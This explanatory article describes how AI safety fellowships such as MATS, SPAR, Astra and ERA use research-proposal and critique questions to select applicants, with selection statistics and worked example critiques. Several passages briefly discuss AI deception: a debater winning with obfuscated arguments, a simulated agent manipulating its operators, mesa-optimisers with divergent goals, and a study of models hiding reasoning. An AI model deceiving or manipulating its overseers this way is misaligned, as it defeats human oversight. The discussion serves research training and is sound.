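# Application questions that ask candidates for AI safety fellowships to propose research ideas or critique published work

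## What the questions ask and where they sit in a selection round

AI safety fellowships are programmes, usually a few months long, in which newcomers study the risks of advanced AI under a mentor who is an established researcher. Places are scarce, and a CV often doesn't show who should get them, so many programmes ask applicants to propose a study, criticise a paper or blog post, or say what an experiment would show. They are looking for research taste, the ability to judge which questions, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing.

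MATS, a large fellowship that began at Stanford as SERI MATS, has the best-documented selection process. It divides its places into streams, each belonging to one mentor or team and often with its own application questions. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to the post *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

### Three kinds of prompt

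The most familiar prompt asks applicants to propose research, for example by describing a follow-up to one of the mentor's papers and explaining how they would carry it out. An applicant who answered questions from nine MATS streams in 2026 wrote in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that the most common theme was a research direction the applicant found interesting.

Other prompts have candidates critique published work. In October 2022, the MATS mentor Vivek Hebbar invited applicants to read *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, or a reply to it, and to analyse one specific point. The post *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces the full set of exercises.

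Other questions require applicants to predict or explain the outcome of an experiment. In an invented example, a team trains a language model to give bad medical advice and then quizzes it on history. The applicant has to predict what its answers will look like and explain why.

The three overlap in practice, since a good proposal usually contains a prediction. SPAR, a remote mentorship programme, advises applicants who describe an experiment to explain why they would run it and what data they expect.

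Programmes use such prompts partly because many applicants have no papers to show. SPAR requires no earlier research experience and reports that many successful mentees had none. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (which studies the inner workings of neural networks), writes in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open* that he sets a laborious application task because he wants the best applicants, "not just those who look good on paper". Mentors also want to see how an applicant thinks about a problem close to the mentor's own, which a transcript or a coding score can't show.

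The prompts supplement a candidate's track record but don't replace it. MATS says on its advice page that its strongest candidates have research or other competency relevant to their stream, and it expects applicants to be familiar with AI risk models already. That expectation favours people who have spent time in the field's reading groups and forums, whichever question they are asked.

### The summer 2026 round at MATS

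MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, is the fullest public account of a selection round. It covers the summer 2026 intake and four earlier cohorts. The round had three stages.

First, applicants filled in a general form, which MATS estimated would take most people one or two hours. They gave their background, chose one or more research tracks and wrote some short answers, including why they ranked certain AI risks highest. A language model screened out applicants who were clearly below a minimum bar. It also gave each applicant an advisory rating, from "strong reject" to "strong advance", for how well they suited particular streams.

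In the second stage a language model scored the surviving applications against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria and levels. For the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI systems, the scores fed into a composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score combined machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Applicants whose experience was far from the streams' work had their research score reduced. The composite runs from 0 to 4. An applicant who scored 3 for research, 2 for technical execution and 4 for soft skills would get 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.8. The policy and governance tracks had their own rubric, with analytical communication in place of technical execution.

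Candidates applied to specific streams only in the third stage. Mentors read their material, invited some to interviews or work tests (tasks that resemble the job), and submitted ranked lists of the people they would accept. Some empirical streams also used a research-taste test based on a fictional scenario. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
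|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stream stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew an invitation or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people on the streams' lists went onto a waitlist.

The largest cut, of 1,187 people, came between the rubric scoring and the stream stage, so a weak score could end an application before the applicant had written anything to a mentor. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three ways around the cut-off: one for 14 people with top coding-test results, one for trainees of Nanda, who runs a parallel process, and one for 133 people advanced on stream recommendations.

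MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the language model had recommended advancing the applicant in 97.7% of the 257 cases where a stream put one on its list. That figure makes the model's advice look more useful than it was, because the model had recommended advancing in 91% of all 9,143 pairings of applicant and stream. The same number of random approvals would have included about 91% of the streams' eventual choices. The strength of the recommendation was still somewhat informative, since streams listed 5.9% of the "strong advance" cases, 2.1% of the "lean advance" cases and under 1% of the rejects.

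Written answers were more prominent in earlier rounds. In 2022, SERI warned applicants of "potentially hard" questions from individual mentors. In summer 2025, mentors still reviewed their applicants independently, and MATS (2025) told candidates that the decision depended mainly on their answers to mentors' questions and on relevant research experience. In winter 2026, mentors still judged candidates primarily on their stream applications, but MATS added a partial central review. Summer 2026 was the first fully centralised round.

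It is still unknown whether centralising review improved the choice of fellows. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares mentors' ratings of fellows in four cohorts up to winter 2026. The averages were between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, with no clear jump when partial central review began. The summer 2026 fellows had no ratings yet.

MATS changed the order again for the winter 2027 round, whose fellows start in January 2027. Applicants to the empirical track took standard tests of research taste and technical skill before stream selection, while applicants to the other tracks went straight to the streams' questions. Those questions usually call for short responses, though in some streams they call for a longer research proposal.

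### Where SPAR, Astra and ERA put their questions

A blogger known as yeedrag applied to all three programmes and described each application process. SPAR asks its essay questions early, with a separate set for each project, and both of the blogger's interviews focused on the essay answers. According to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, the project's mentor has "complete control" over whom to work with.

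Astra, an in-person fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, relies on longer tasks after the initial form. On its empirical track, the blogger had five hours to take a given topic, form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Individual streams added essay tasks, for instance on a particular phenomenon or research questions worth asking. ERA, another in-person fellowship, asks for spoken answers. Applicants who pass the first form see a prompt on screen and have 30 seconds to think and five minutes to record a response. Those who pass that round have an hour-long live interview.

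The format changes what a question can measure. Applicants with a week to write can look up earlier work, try an idea on friends and discard a bad first draft. In ERA's recorded round, they have thirty seconds to think and must rely on what they already know, so it probably favors people already immersed in the field more than a take-home proposal does.

### What an answer can show

An applicant might propose testing whether a lie detector built from one language model's internal activity still works on another model. A mentor might like this answer for several reasons, and not all of them support the same conclusion about the applicant.

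A proposal's strength may lie in the applicant's knowledge of the literature, such as which detectors have failed to transfer before, which can be learned by reading. It may instead lie in the originality of the idea. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* advises against proposing a follow-up that a paper itself suggests, because copying it shows no original thought. Or the strength may lie in making the idea concrete by specifying which two models and which lies to use, what score would count as success, and what early result would end the project. Hebbar told his applicants that one of his 2022 questions was largely a test of thinking concretely, and he asked for detailed pseudocode because verbal descriptions often hide the difficulty.

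Calibration is a separate quality, meaning that an applicant's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Reviewers can find some evidence of calibration in a single answer, from its hedges and the ways the applicant says the idea could fail, but measuring it takes many predictions with known outcomes. Clear writing improves every answer, but it may also make a lack of substance harder to notice.

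Finally, a mentor may rate a proposal highly simply because they agree with it. Mentors who already think lie detectors matter will find the proposal well motivated, while those who consider them a dead end may mark it down. MATS has openly measured one kind of agreement by comparing each applicant's ranking of AI risks with a reference order. Agreement is much harder to separate from quality in a free-form answer.

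### Four measures used to judge the questions

Researchers who check whether a score or a question works rely on a few statistics.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant from the selected group scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant from the rest. Suppose streams list two applicants, with scores of 3.1 and 2.4, and leave out three, with 2.8, 2.0 and 1.5. That gives six pairs of one listed and one unlisted applicant. The listed one has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to the outcome would give 0.5.

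Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree, on a scale from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical). The usual formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of people and d is the gap between a person's two positions. If a mentor ranks four applicants A, B, C, D and rubric scores give the order B, A, C, D, then A and B each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

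The correlation between a stream's ordering of candidates and the composite can vary widely by chance when lists are short. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, it ranges from −0.60 to 0.88, on lists that mostly hold between 5 and 13 people. With five people, chance alone produces a value at least as far from zero as 0.6 about a third of the time. The spread is consistent with mentors wanting different things, but it doesn't establish that they do.

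An agreement rate is the share of pairs in which two judges pick the same proposal as the better one. If they judge ten pairs and agree on seven, the rate is 70%. Judges who chose at random would agree 50% of the time on average.

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people who have already passed a filter. Suppose eight applicants come first to eighth on a test, and their later performance ranks them, in that order, 2nd, 4th, 1st, 3rd, 6th, 8th, 5th and 7th. The rank correlation across all eight is 0.76. If a programme admits only the top four, it has performance records only for the applicants who ranked 2nd, 4th, 1st and 3rd. The correlation among them is zero, so the test would look worthless from those records even though it was informative.

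MATS reports in *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* that its composite score predicted whether an applicant landed on a stream's list with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical-track applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who applied to streams. The higher figure is inflated because a low score itself kept most people from reaching a mentor, while the lower one is reduced by range restriction. MATS considers 0.68 the fairer test, which seems right for judging how mentors respond to the applicants they actually see. Filtering also makes a result in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* hard to interpret. Among 87 heavily filtered applicants, the composite had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with marks on a take-home test.

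### The MATS analysis and its limits

These figures come from an analysis made up of 31 short studies, prepared to help plan the autumn 2026 round. Its unnamed author had MATS's application records and mentors' ratings of past fellows, and makes recommendations in the first person, which suggests the author was on MATS's staff or working for them. An AI assistant probably did part of the work, because the method notes mention a "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for standing instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant.

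For the 2026 round, the main outcome is whether a stream listed an applicant. This reflects mentors' preferences, and mentors can be wrong about who will do good research. The analysis makes no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so a few striking results may be luck. It relies on repetition across cohorts to filter out such results. A fault in the 2026 form swapped two panels and made many answers about earlier courses and research programmes unreliable.

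Some of the written conclusions contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are safer to rely on. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* states that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings in every cohort, but its table gives 8%, 34% and 26%. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states that the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

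Even these figures depend on who counts as having reached the third stage of the 2026 round. The summary describes a cut to about 600 people. The table of stages gives 804, based on the furthest stage in each applicant's record, and MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives 1,059. Mentors listed 24% of the people who got that far if the total is 804, or 18% if it is 1,059.

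## Criticising an alignment proposal: the 2022 MATS questions

In October 2022, applicants who wanted to work with Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares at MATS were given four problems about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose researchers, including Yudkowsky, had long argued that most plans for controlling advanced AI would fail.

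The mentors called the problems "basically research questions" and expected good answers to be useful as research. According to *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, MIRI also planned to award prizes, probably of around $5,000, for excellent submissions. Applicants did not have to answer everything. Hebbar and Soares advised them to focus on one or two of the hard problems and required them to attempt either the first or the second.

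SERI, which ran MATS at the time, had reason to let mentors set such demanding questions. It considered mentors' time its scarcest resource, and that spring it had said it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one.

### Finding the flaw and repairing it

For the first problem, applicants picked an alignment proposal, meaning a plan for training or supervising a powerful AI so that it stays under control. They also picked a task for the AI, which the mentors wanted to be specific. The mentors' example was a system with cameras and motion sensors that must protect a diamond in a room from robbers and drones.

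Applicants first described the training process in as much concrete detail as they could. Then they chose two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments from *AGI Ruin* and wrote about 250 words on each. They had to explain what the argument meant for the proposal, decide whether it was valid, and describe what would go wrong during training. They also had to look for loopholes in the argument.

Applicants then had about 200 words to suggest a change to the proposal, or a line of research, that would get around one of the arguments, and to say whether they expected the change to work. If they expected it to fail, they had to say whether more brainstorming along the same lines might succeed or whether some fundamental obstacle ruled that out. In an optional last part, they could name the broadest class of proposals that their objections would defeat.

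Hebbar and Soares didn't state what this problem was for, but its structure gives a fair idea. *AGI Ruin* claims that training an AI to do something on the outside doesn't determine what it wants on the inside. Applicants needed to understand this claim, not just repeat it, to say at what point in the training of a diamond guard it would cause trouble and what the guard would then do. The problem also asked them to look for loopholes, which explicitly allowed them to disagree with a document written by Soares's colleague. The optional part tested whether they could go from finding one flaw to explaining why a whole family of plans has it.

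### Designing a diamond maximiser

In the second problem, applicants had to describe a scheme that would produce an AI pursuing as much diamond in the universe as possible, a much simpler goal that replaced "human values". They could assume a computer with unlimited speed and memory.

These two simplifications remove the arguments about what humans value and how much computing a plan would need, leaving the difficulty of making a machine pursue any chosen target at all. Soares made this point when he criticised another researcher's plan for building a diamond maximiser. He argued that anyone who could reliably aim an AI at one simple thing, even in an unrealistic model, would have learned something significant about aiming intelligence at targets in general. He objected that the plan amounted to training the system around diamonds and hoping that some concern for diamonds survived.

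This was Hebbar's test of concrete thinking. The mentors wanted pseudocode. If applicants used deep learning, the mentors also wanted them to specify the network's architecture and loss function (the quantity that training reduces) and explain why the system would behave as intended in new situations.

Applicants also had to write down every difficulty they noticed, imagine that they had run the scheme and it had failed, and say how. Even people with no promising scheme had to submit their ideas and explain why the failed ones didn't work. This requirement is sensible for a problem that nobody has solved, because a mentor can't rank applicants by whose solution works. The explanations show whether applicants can find the flaws in their own ideas, which a finished essay tends to hide. Polish didn't matter, which probably helps people who think well but write slowly.

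One applicant later published an expanded answer to this problem. The scheme was to simulate the physics of the universe for every possible AI design, calculate how much diamond each would lead to, and build the design that led to the most. The applicant then raised several problems, including that the simulation might not be fine-grained enough to recognise diamond, and that a search over so many simulated universes might turn up a hostile agent that manipulates the people running it. They gave the scheme about a 30% chance of working if there were no further important problems, and no more than 15% after allowing for problems they had probably missed. They also conceded that the approach was useless without the infinite computer.

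A mentor can learn a lot from that answer even if the scheme is hopeless, because the applicant identified the worst problem, put numbers on their doubts and lowered those numbers to allow for unknown flaws. But the published version is longer than the original, so readers can't tell how much of this the mentors saw.

### Distilling a post and analysing one point

The mentors said they used the third problem mainly to find good technical distillers, people who can explain difficult research clearly, but that they also learned something about would-be researchers from the answers. Applicants chose a long technical text, such as the report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows even when humans can't check) or the posts on shard theory, an account of how trained systems acquire values. They condensed its main idea into 100 words or fewer, used another 100 words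 to describe what would have to be true of the world for the idea to work, and then summarised the key points.

The second of those summaries is harder, because authors often leave the conditions for success unstated and the applicant has to work them out. Doing so is also a large part of writing a critique, since the next step is to ask whether those conditions hold.

For the fourth problem, applicants analysed a single point from *AGI Ruin* or from a reply to it by either the researcher Paul Christiano or DeepMind's alignment team. They didn't have to disagree with the point. This was the most open of the four prompts, with no steps to follow, so choosing the point was part of the test. An applicant could argue well and still show poor judgement about what matters by picking a claim that little else depends on.

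### An illustrative critique of safety via debate

The following example is invented, but it uses a real proposal from the mentors' list. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed safety via debate in 2018. In this method, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a system that lies will lose, because its opponent can expose the lie.

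Take the objection that humans can't evaluate the output of a system much smarter than they are. A weak critique might read:

> Debate depends on a human judge. A superhuman AI will be far better at persuasion than any human is at spotting tricks, so it will be able to convince the judge of false things. Debate therefore does not solve the problem.

This critique repeats the objection with the word "debate" added. The people who proposed debate knew that humans are easy to fool, and they included a second debater to address that problem. The critique doesn't explain why the second debater fails to solve it.

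A stronger critique might read:

> The second debater protects the judge only if it can point to a specific false step. Suppose the first debater defends a reactor design with an argument of 200 steps, each 99.5% likely to be true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is about 37%. The second debater can say there is probably a mistake somewhere, but it could say the same about a sound argument of that length. I expect debate to fail when an argument is long and neither side can locate the flaw, and to work when arguments are short. I would change my mind if honest debaters exposed hidden flaws as often in long arguments as in short ones.

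In this version, the applicant concedes that debate may sometimes work and identifies the condition under which it doesn't. A mentor can dispute the criticism, for instance by denying that the steps are independent. The criticism also suggests a repair: accept only arguments with enough separate lines of evidence for the conclusion to survive a few mistaken steps. To satisfy the instructions, the applicant would have to add the repair's drawback, which is that a true answer that depends on one long proof would now lose.

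Beth Barnes described this weakness in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments, and many regular readers of alignment forums know it. A mentor may therefore not be able to tell whether an applicant worked it out independently or recalled it from a reading group.

### How the reading favours insiders

The mentors warned that the distillation problem involved "on the order of 10 to 100 pages" of reading. At three minutes a page, that takes between half an hour and five hours before the applicant writes anything. People already active in the field may have read the same posts months earlier. Each mentor in that round also set separate questions, so a newcomer applying to several streams had to spend more time preparing for each one.

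The diamond problem was already well known in MIRI's circle, so it may be less fair than its lack of a reading list suggests. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment ideas, sets out many of the difficulties such a machine would face. One is whether the machine would keep its goal as it changed itself. Another is the anvil problem, in which an AI fails to realise that its own hardware is part of the world and can break. An applicant who had read the entry could list these as difficulties "noticed" without having to discover them, as a newcomer would.

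Hebbar and Soares partly offset this by supplying a list of proposals for the first problem, including debate, so newcomers could start without knowing which plans the field took seriously. They recommended that applicants choose a proposal they already knew or one from *11 Proposals*, a survey post, to avoid wasting time on difficult write-ups. They also warned that one popular item, eliciting latent knowledge, was a problem statement and would need extra work to become a proposal.

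The physicist couldn't learn from the list which objections the field had already answered. That knowledge separates the weak debate critique from the strong one, and people mostly pick it up from comment threads and conversation. The proposals also came largely from the mentors' own small research community, and an applicant who thought all the proposals addressed the wrong problem had little room to say so. People also disagree more broadly about whether programmes should select for shared views at all.

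### What became of the answers

Hebbar and Soares do not appear to have published a rubric, marks or a list of prize-winners. The post that reproduces the questions says they focus people on core problems and help them notice their own confusions, but it reports no results. In a comment, a member of Hebbar's team who had helped with the exercises asked the post's author why readers should spend time on these questions rather than on other mentors' questions.

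There is a little evidence about who was selected. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa recalls that Hebbar's team at MIRI took on James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen from MATS around January 2023. MATS's *Thomas Larsen* lists Larsen in the summer 2022 cohort under another mentor, John Wentworth, before he joined the Soares stream. Two people are too few to show a bias towards insiders, and Larsen's earlier months of research may have made him better at the work. There is no public record of how much the written answers counted in either decision.

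### Critique prompts from other mentors

Dan Hendrycks, another mentor in the same round, told applicants that developing research taste "requires critiquing and evaluating others' arguments". He asked them to criticise a prominent work or agenda in alignment theory in 250 to 500 words. They also had to summarise two posts from the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, and could earn extra credit for substantive disagreement.

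One applicant posted a full set of answers under the title *SERI MATS*. For the critique, they chose *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. The paper warns that training can produce a model that itself pursues a goal, which may differ from the one the designers trained it on. The applicant complained that the paper had little empirical evidence, concentrated on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and left out language models, and proposed few solutions.

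The complaint about language models is the most promising of these, because it challenges an assumption about what advanced AI will look like. To make it convincing, the applicant would have needed to name a step in the paper's argument that fails for a language model. The complaint about solutions is much weaker, since a paper can identify a real problem without solving it.

The same applicant criticised *Pragmatic AI Safety* more effectively. *Pragmatic AI Safety* calls safety culture the most important indirect influence on AI safety, and the applicant pointed out that this claim rests largely on one expert's authority. They also pointed out that safety culture overlaps with other items on its list, such as safety budgets and team size. Both points concern a particular claim and could be answered by producing data or redrawing the categories.

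Hubinger himself set a critique question in a later round. MATS's *Deceptive Alignment* lists his two required questions, each with a long written response. In the first, applicants summarised the most important arguments of *Risks from Learned Optimization* without using its special terminology. In the second, they could explain which of the paper's arguments was most likely to be wrong, or write an essay either on where most of the existential risk from AI comes from or on a training process that might reduce the danger.

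The ban on jargon is a good way to limit the advantage of insiders. People who know a field's vocabulary can write fluent sentences without being able to say what they mean, and the ban makes them explain their ideas in plain words. It doesn't disadvantage newcomers who understood the paper. The invitation to attack the mentor's own work is harder to assess. Hubinger knew the arguments better than almost anyone, so he was well placed to spot a shallow objection. But he presumably had his own doubts about the paper, and an applicant who happened to share them would have looked perceptive.

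### How far graders agree about a critique

These mentors all relied on their own reading of the answers. The best evidence on whether other readers would have agreed comes from outside the fellowships. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) gathered 951 critiques of 442 texts, ranging from single statements to long essays, and rated the critiques by hand. About half of the critiques came from language models. The researchers wanted to help AI systems reason about questions that have no accessible right answer, as in philosophy. Like a mentor who sets a critique question, they bet that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree on whether an argument is any good.

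#### The rubric

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. The two most important are centrality, which is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength, which is how fully the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes.

Suppose an author argues that a conclusion follows if either of two independent claims is true, and that each claim is 50% likely. The conclusion is then 75% likely. Refuting one claim lowers this to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on that claim has a centrality of about 0.33. If the attack succeeds completely, its strength is 1, and centrality times strength is also about 0.33.

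On this scale, the weak critique of debate might get 1 for centrality, because the human judge is essential to the plan, and 0.1 for strength, for a product of 0.1. The strong critique might get 0.7 for centrality, because debate would still work for short arguments, and 0.9 for strength, for a product of 0.63.

The other scores cover correctness (how much of the critique is true), clarity, dead weight (irrelevant or empty material), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. To set the overall score, raters start with the product and adjust it for insight, errors and padding. Cooper and colleagues included clarity partly because obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate.

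Two of their rules would need changing for a fellowship. Under the first, a critique loses no points if the rater had already thought of it, which is right for judging an argument but doesn't measure the applicant's originality. Under the second, a critique that exposes a loophole in an alignment technique scores highly even if the loophole is easy to patch, whereas Hebbar and Soares wanted to know whether a flaw was fundamental.

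#### Two critiques that look alike

One example in the dataset shows why grading requires care. The position is a supposed proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique opens almost identically but objects that the second premise contains the hidden "ought", since calling all of that person's beliefs true also endorses her moral beliefs. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

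Claude Opus 4, a language model from 2025, gave the first critique a score of 0.9 and praised its precision. A mentor in a hurry could make the same mistake, because both critiques sound like they were written by someone who knows how to criticise an argument.

#### The size of the disagreements

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers used a weighted gap, in which Δ is the difference between the two raters' scores:

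gap = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

If the reference rater scores clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, each with half the weight. A gap of 0 means the ratings are identical.

One of the larger disagreements was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only active interference by other people can. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall and Caspar Oesterheld gave it 0.78. They also differed on strength (0.30 and 0.83), correctness (0.34 and 0.95) and clarity (1.00 and 0.86). The weighted gap between their scores is about 0.40, with weights of 0.5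 for overall, 0.2 for strength, and 0.1 each for correctness and clarity.

The average gap was much smaller. Cooper rated nearly every critique, so the researchers compared her first ratings with those of the other main raters and OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Rater compared with Cooper | Critiques | Average gap | GPT-5's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
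| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The human raters' scores were consistently closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, and GPT-5 was the best of the models tested in 2025. The raters were therefore responding to something in the critiques that GPT-5 partly missed. But the averages would look worse for serious applications, because many critiques in the dataset are plainly bad and raters easily agree about those. The average overall score is only a little above 0.3. Raters found it harder to assign precise strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, which is the range mentors work in when they choose between several decent answers.

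#### What discussion changed

The researchers also ran a closer test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. They rated without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating because of an argument, never merely because others disagreed.

The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Some of that closeness is automatic, because each person's final ratings form part of the average. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank until no two raters differed by more than 0.3. Raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion still largely agreed about its strength, which is encouraging for mentors who worry that they only reward critiques they agree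 with.

Cooper had also checked most of her own ratings before the meetings, with language models' judgements available to her. That reduced her average distance from 0.123 to 0.077. She and her colleagues thought the second look had helped a lot, and the models only a little. For a mentor with no one to consult, rereading the answers on another day may be the easiest way to improve the ratings.

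Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views about how much detail a refutation needs. Raters also disagreed about whether a point was already "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would know it and hold the position anyway. One text proposed that the state should make every district's ethnic mix match the country's, relocating households if necessary. A critique replied that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave this critique overall scores from 0.13 to 0.70, and they differed over how far the proposal's author had already considered that objection.

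The same uncertainty affects the weak critique of debate. A newcomer may not know that debate researchers have already considered the objection about gullible judges, and two mentors could reasonably differ over how much to penalise that ignorance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that more context in the position text would prevent some of these disputes. A programme could provide that context by giving every applicant the same short proposal along with the standard objections and replies. Grades would probably become more consistent, and applicants who had never read the forums would be at less of a disadvantage, but applicants could no longer show judgement in choosing what to criticise.

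#### Limits on applying the results

The six raters, most of them collaborators on the project, may share standards that other experts would reject. The researchers acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the dataset largely reflects one person's judgement. This also affects later work that uses the dataset, such as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which scores language models by their distance from a single reference rater on 747 critiques.

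The subject matter is another difficulty. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the announcement of an early version, says that only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory. Raters who agree about Aunt Dahlia may not agree about how neural networks generalise, where their forecasts about technology affect their judgments. Agreement about research proposals is a further question, because a grader must also guess whether the work would succeed.

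Mentors also have far less time than these raters had. The raters took five to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and more than half an hour for some. If 100 applicants each criticised a proposal on three points, a mentor who spent ten minutes on each point would need 50 hours to assess them all once, without rereading any or discussing them with a colleague.

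## Proposing a follow-up study to a prospective mentor

Applicants who propose a study have to choose an unanswered question, whereas those who criticise a paper have a finished text to work on. Mentors usually want a follow-up, meaning a study that extends one of their papers or fits their wider research agenda.

### How much the applicant gets to choose

Some mentors leave applicants almost nothing to propose. Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, planned most of the projects in his MATS stream himself and matched people to them. MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, which seems to date from the winter 2023–24 round, lists some of his questions. He asked applicants to say in about one sentence how excited they were to take on "a well-scoped research project (vs. pursue a project that you scope out)", and to describe in three to five sentences an area of technical work that interested them.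 Perez was willing to be more flexible about project choice with people who had already led at least two machine-learning projects.

SPAR's mentors also define their projects before anyone applies. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, some much more specific than others. In Wen Xing's project, mentees test whether a language model that hides its reasoning is being deceptive or just following instructions. The experiment is already designed. Mentees tell the model to hide something harmless, tell it in the same words to hide something harmful, and see whether it obeys less often in the harmful case. Katja Grace, by contrast, offered mentees the data from four rounds of a survey on AI progress and asked them to look for patterns and publish what they found.

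Other mentors set the topic but let applicants choose the study. MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability*, apparently from the same round as Perez's questions, describes what Erik Jenner and Stephen Casper asked. Jenner wanted two answers of 400 to 800 words. In one, applicants had to suggest a task for a benchmark of mechanistic anomaly detection, a way of noticing that a model has reached its answer by an unusual internal route. In the other, they had to choose a neural network behaviour they would be excited to explain.

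Casper allowed about 250 words per answer and set three readings. He asked applicants for "a proposal for work involving one of the three types of projects" he had described, or something similar. The projects concerned editing what a model knows, restricting a model to its intended uses, and detecting dishonesty. He cared about the reasons for the experiment and the ideas in it, and didn't want applicants to spend time on polish or a thorough literature review. A companion question combined critique and proposal by asking applicants to find a gap between what researchers in some area assume and what high-stakes safety would need, then suggest ways to close it.

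Jessica Rumbelow, another mentor in that round, set a puzzle in which applicants could send a trained model as many inputs as they liked but see only its outputs. She asked, "What can you find out about what this model has learned", and how the answer would change with access to gradients, which show how the output shifts when the input changes slightly. She told applicants to stop after two hours and hand in their rough notes.

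The most open prompts let applicants choose the question as well. In autumn 2026, a MATS stream on economic disempowerment, the possible loss of people's economic power as AI takes over their work, offered three project outlines. According to MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, applicants could "sharpen these proposals into a more specific question incorporating their own interests" or propose their own project. Lee Sharkey, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, required all his applicants to write a project proposal. Astra's tasks can be similarly open. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* seeks people who can handle "difficult and unscoped problems" for its strategy and governance stream.

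Narrow prompts produce answers that a mentor can compare. Open ones show whether an applicant can pick a good question, but they also favor people who know what the mentor likes. In MATS's *AI Interpretability*, for example, Sharkey published a long list of example projects and predicted that inventing a different one would neither help nor hurt an applicant's chances. He was most excited by people who could find good directions and pursue them independently, but he expected most applicants to be worse than he was at finding directions he liked.

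Nanda's criteria in the same round had a similar tension, because an idea had to surprise him and still address a question he cared about. He wanted applicants to propose experiments he hadn't thought of. He also admitted that shared research taste counted, though he advised applicants not to optimise for it.

The proposal often has little effect on what the fellow later works on. Casper told applicants that their proposals didn't commit them to anything. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, some mentors assign the project's direction and others give fellows wide latitude. Anthropic's mentors, who share one application, pitch projects after the programme starts and give fellows about a week to try them out. A mentor can therefore admire a proposal and admit the applicant without wanting to supervise that study.

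### Turning a suggested follow-up into a better one

This invented example starts from a real suggestion. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a MATS mentor, studied a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Researchers who study such networks look for directions in the internal activity that represent concepts such as "this box will move left". They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from that activity.

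Garriga-Alonso's team manually found directions that had much more causal effect on the network than those found by probes and other automatic methods. He attributes the difference to correlations between concepts. In MATS's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, he suggests a follow-up study to design a way of training probes that recovers the directions his team already has.

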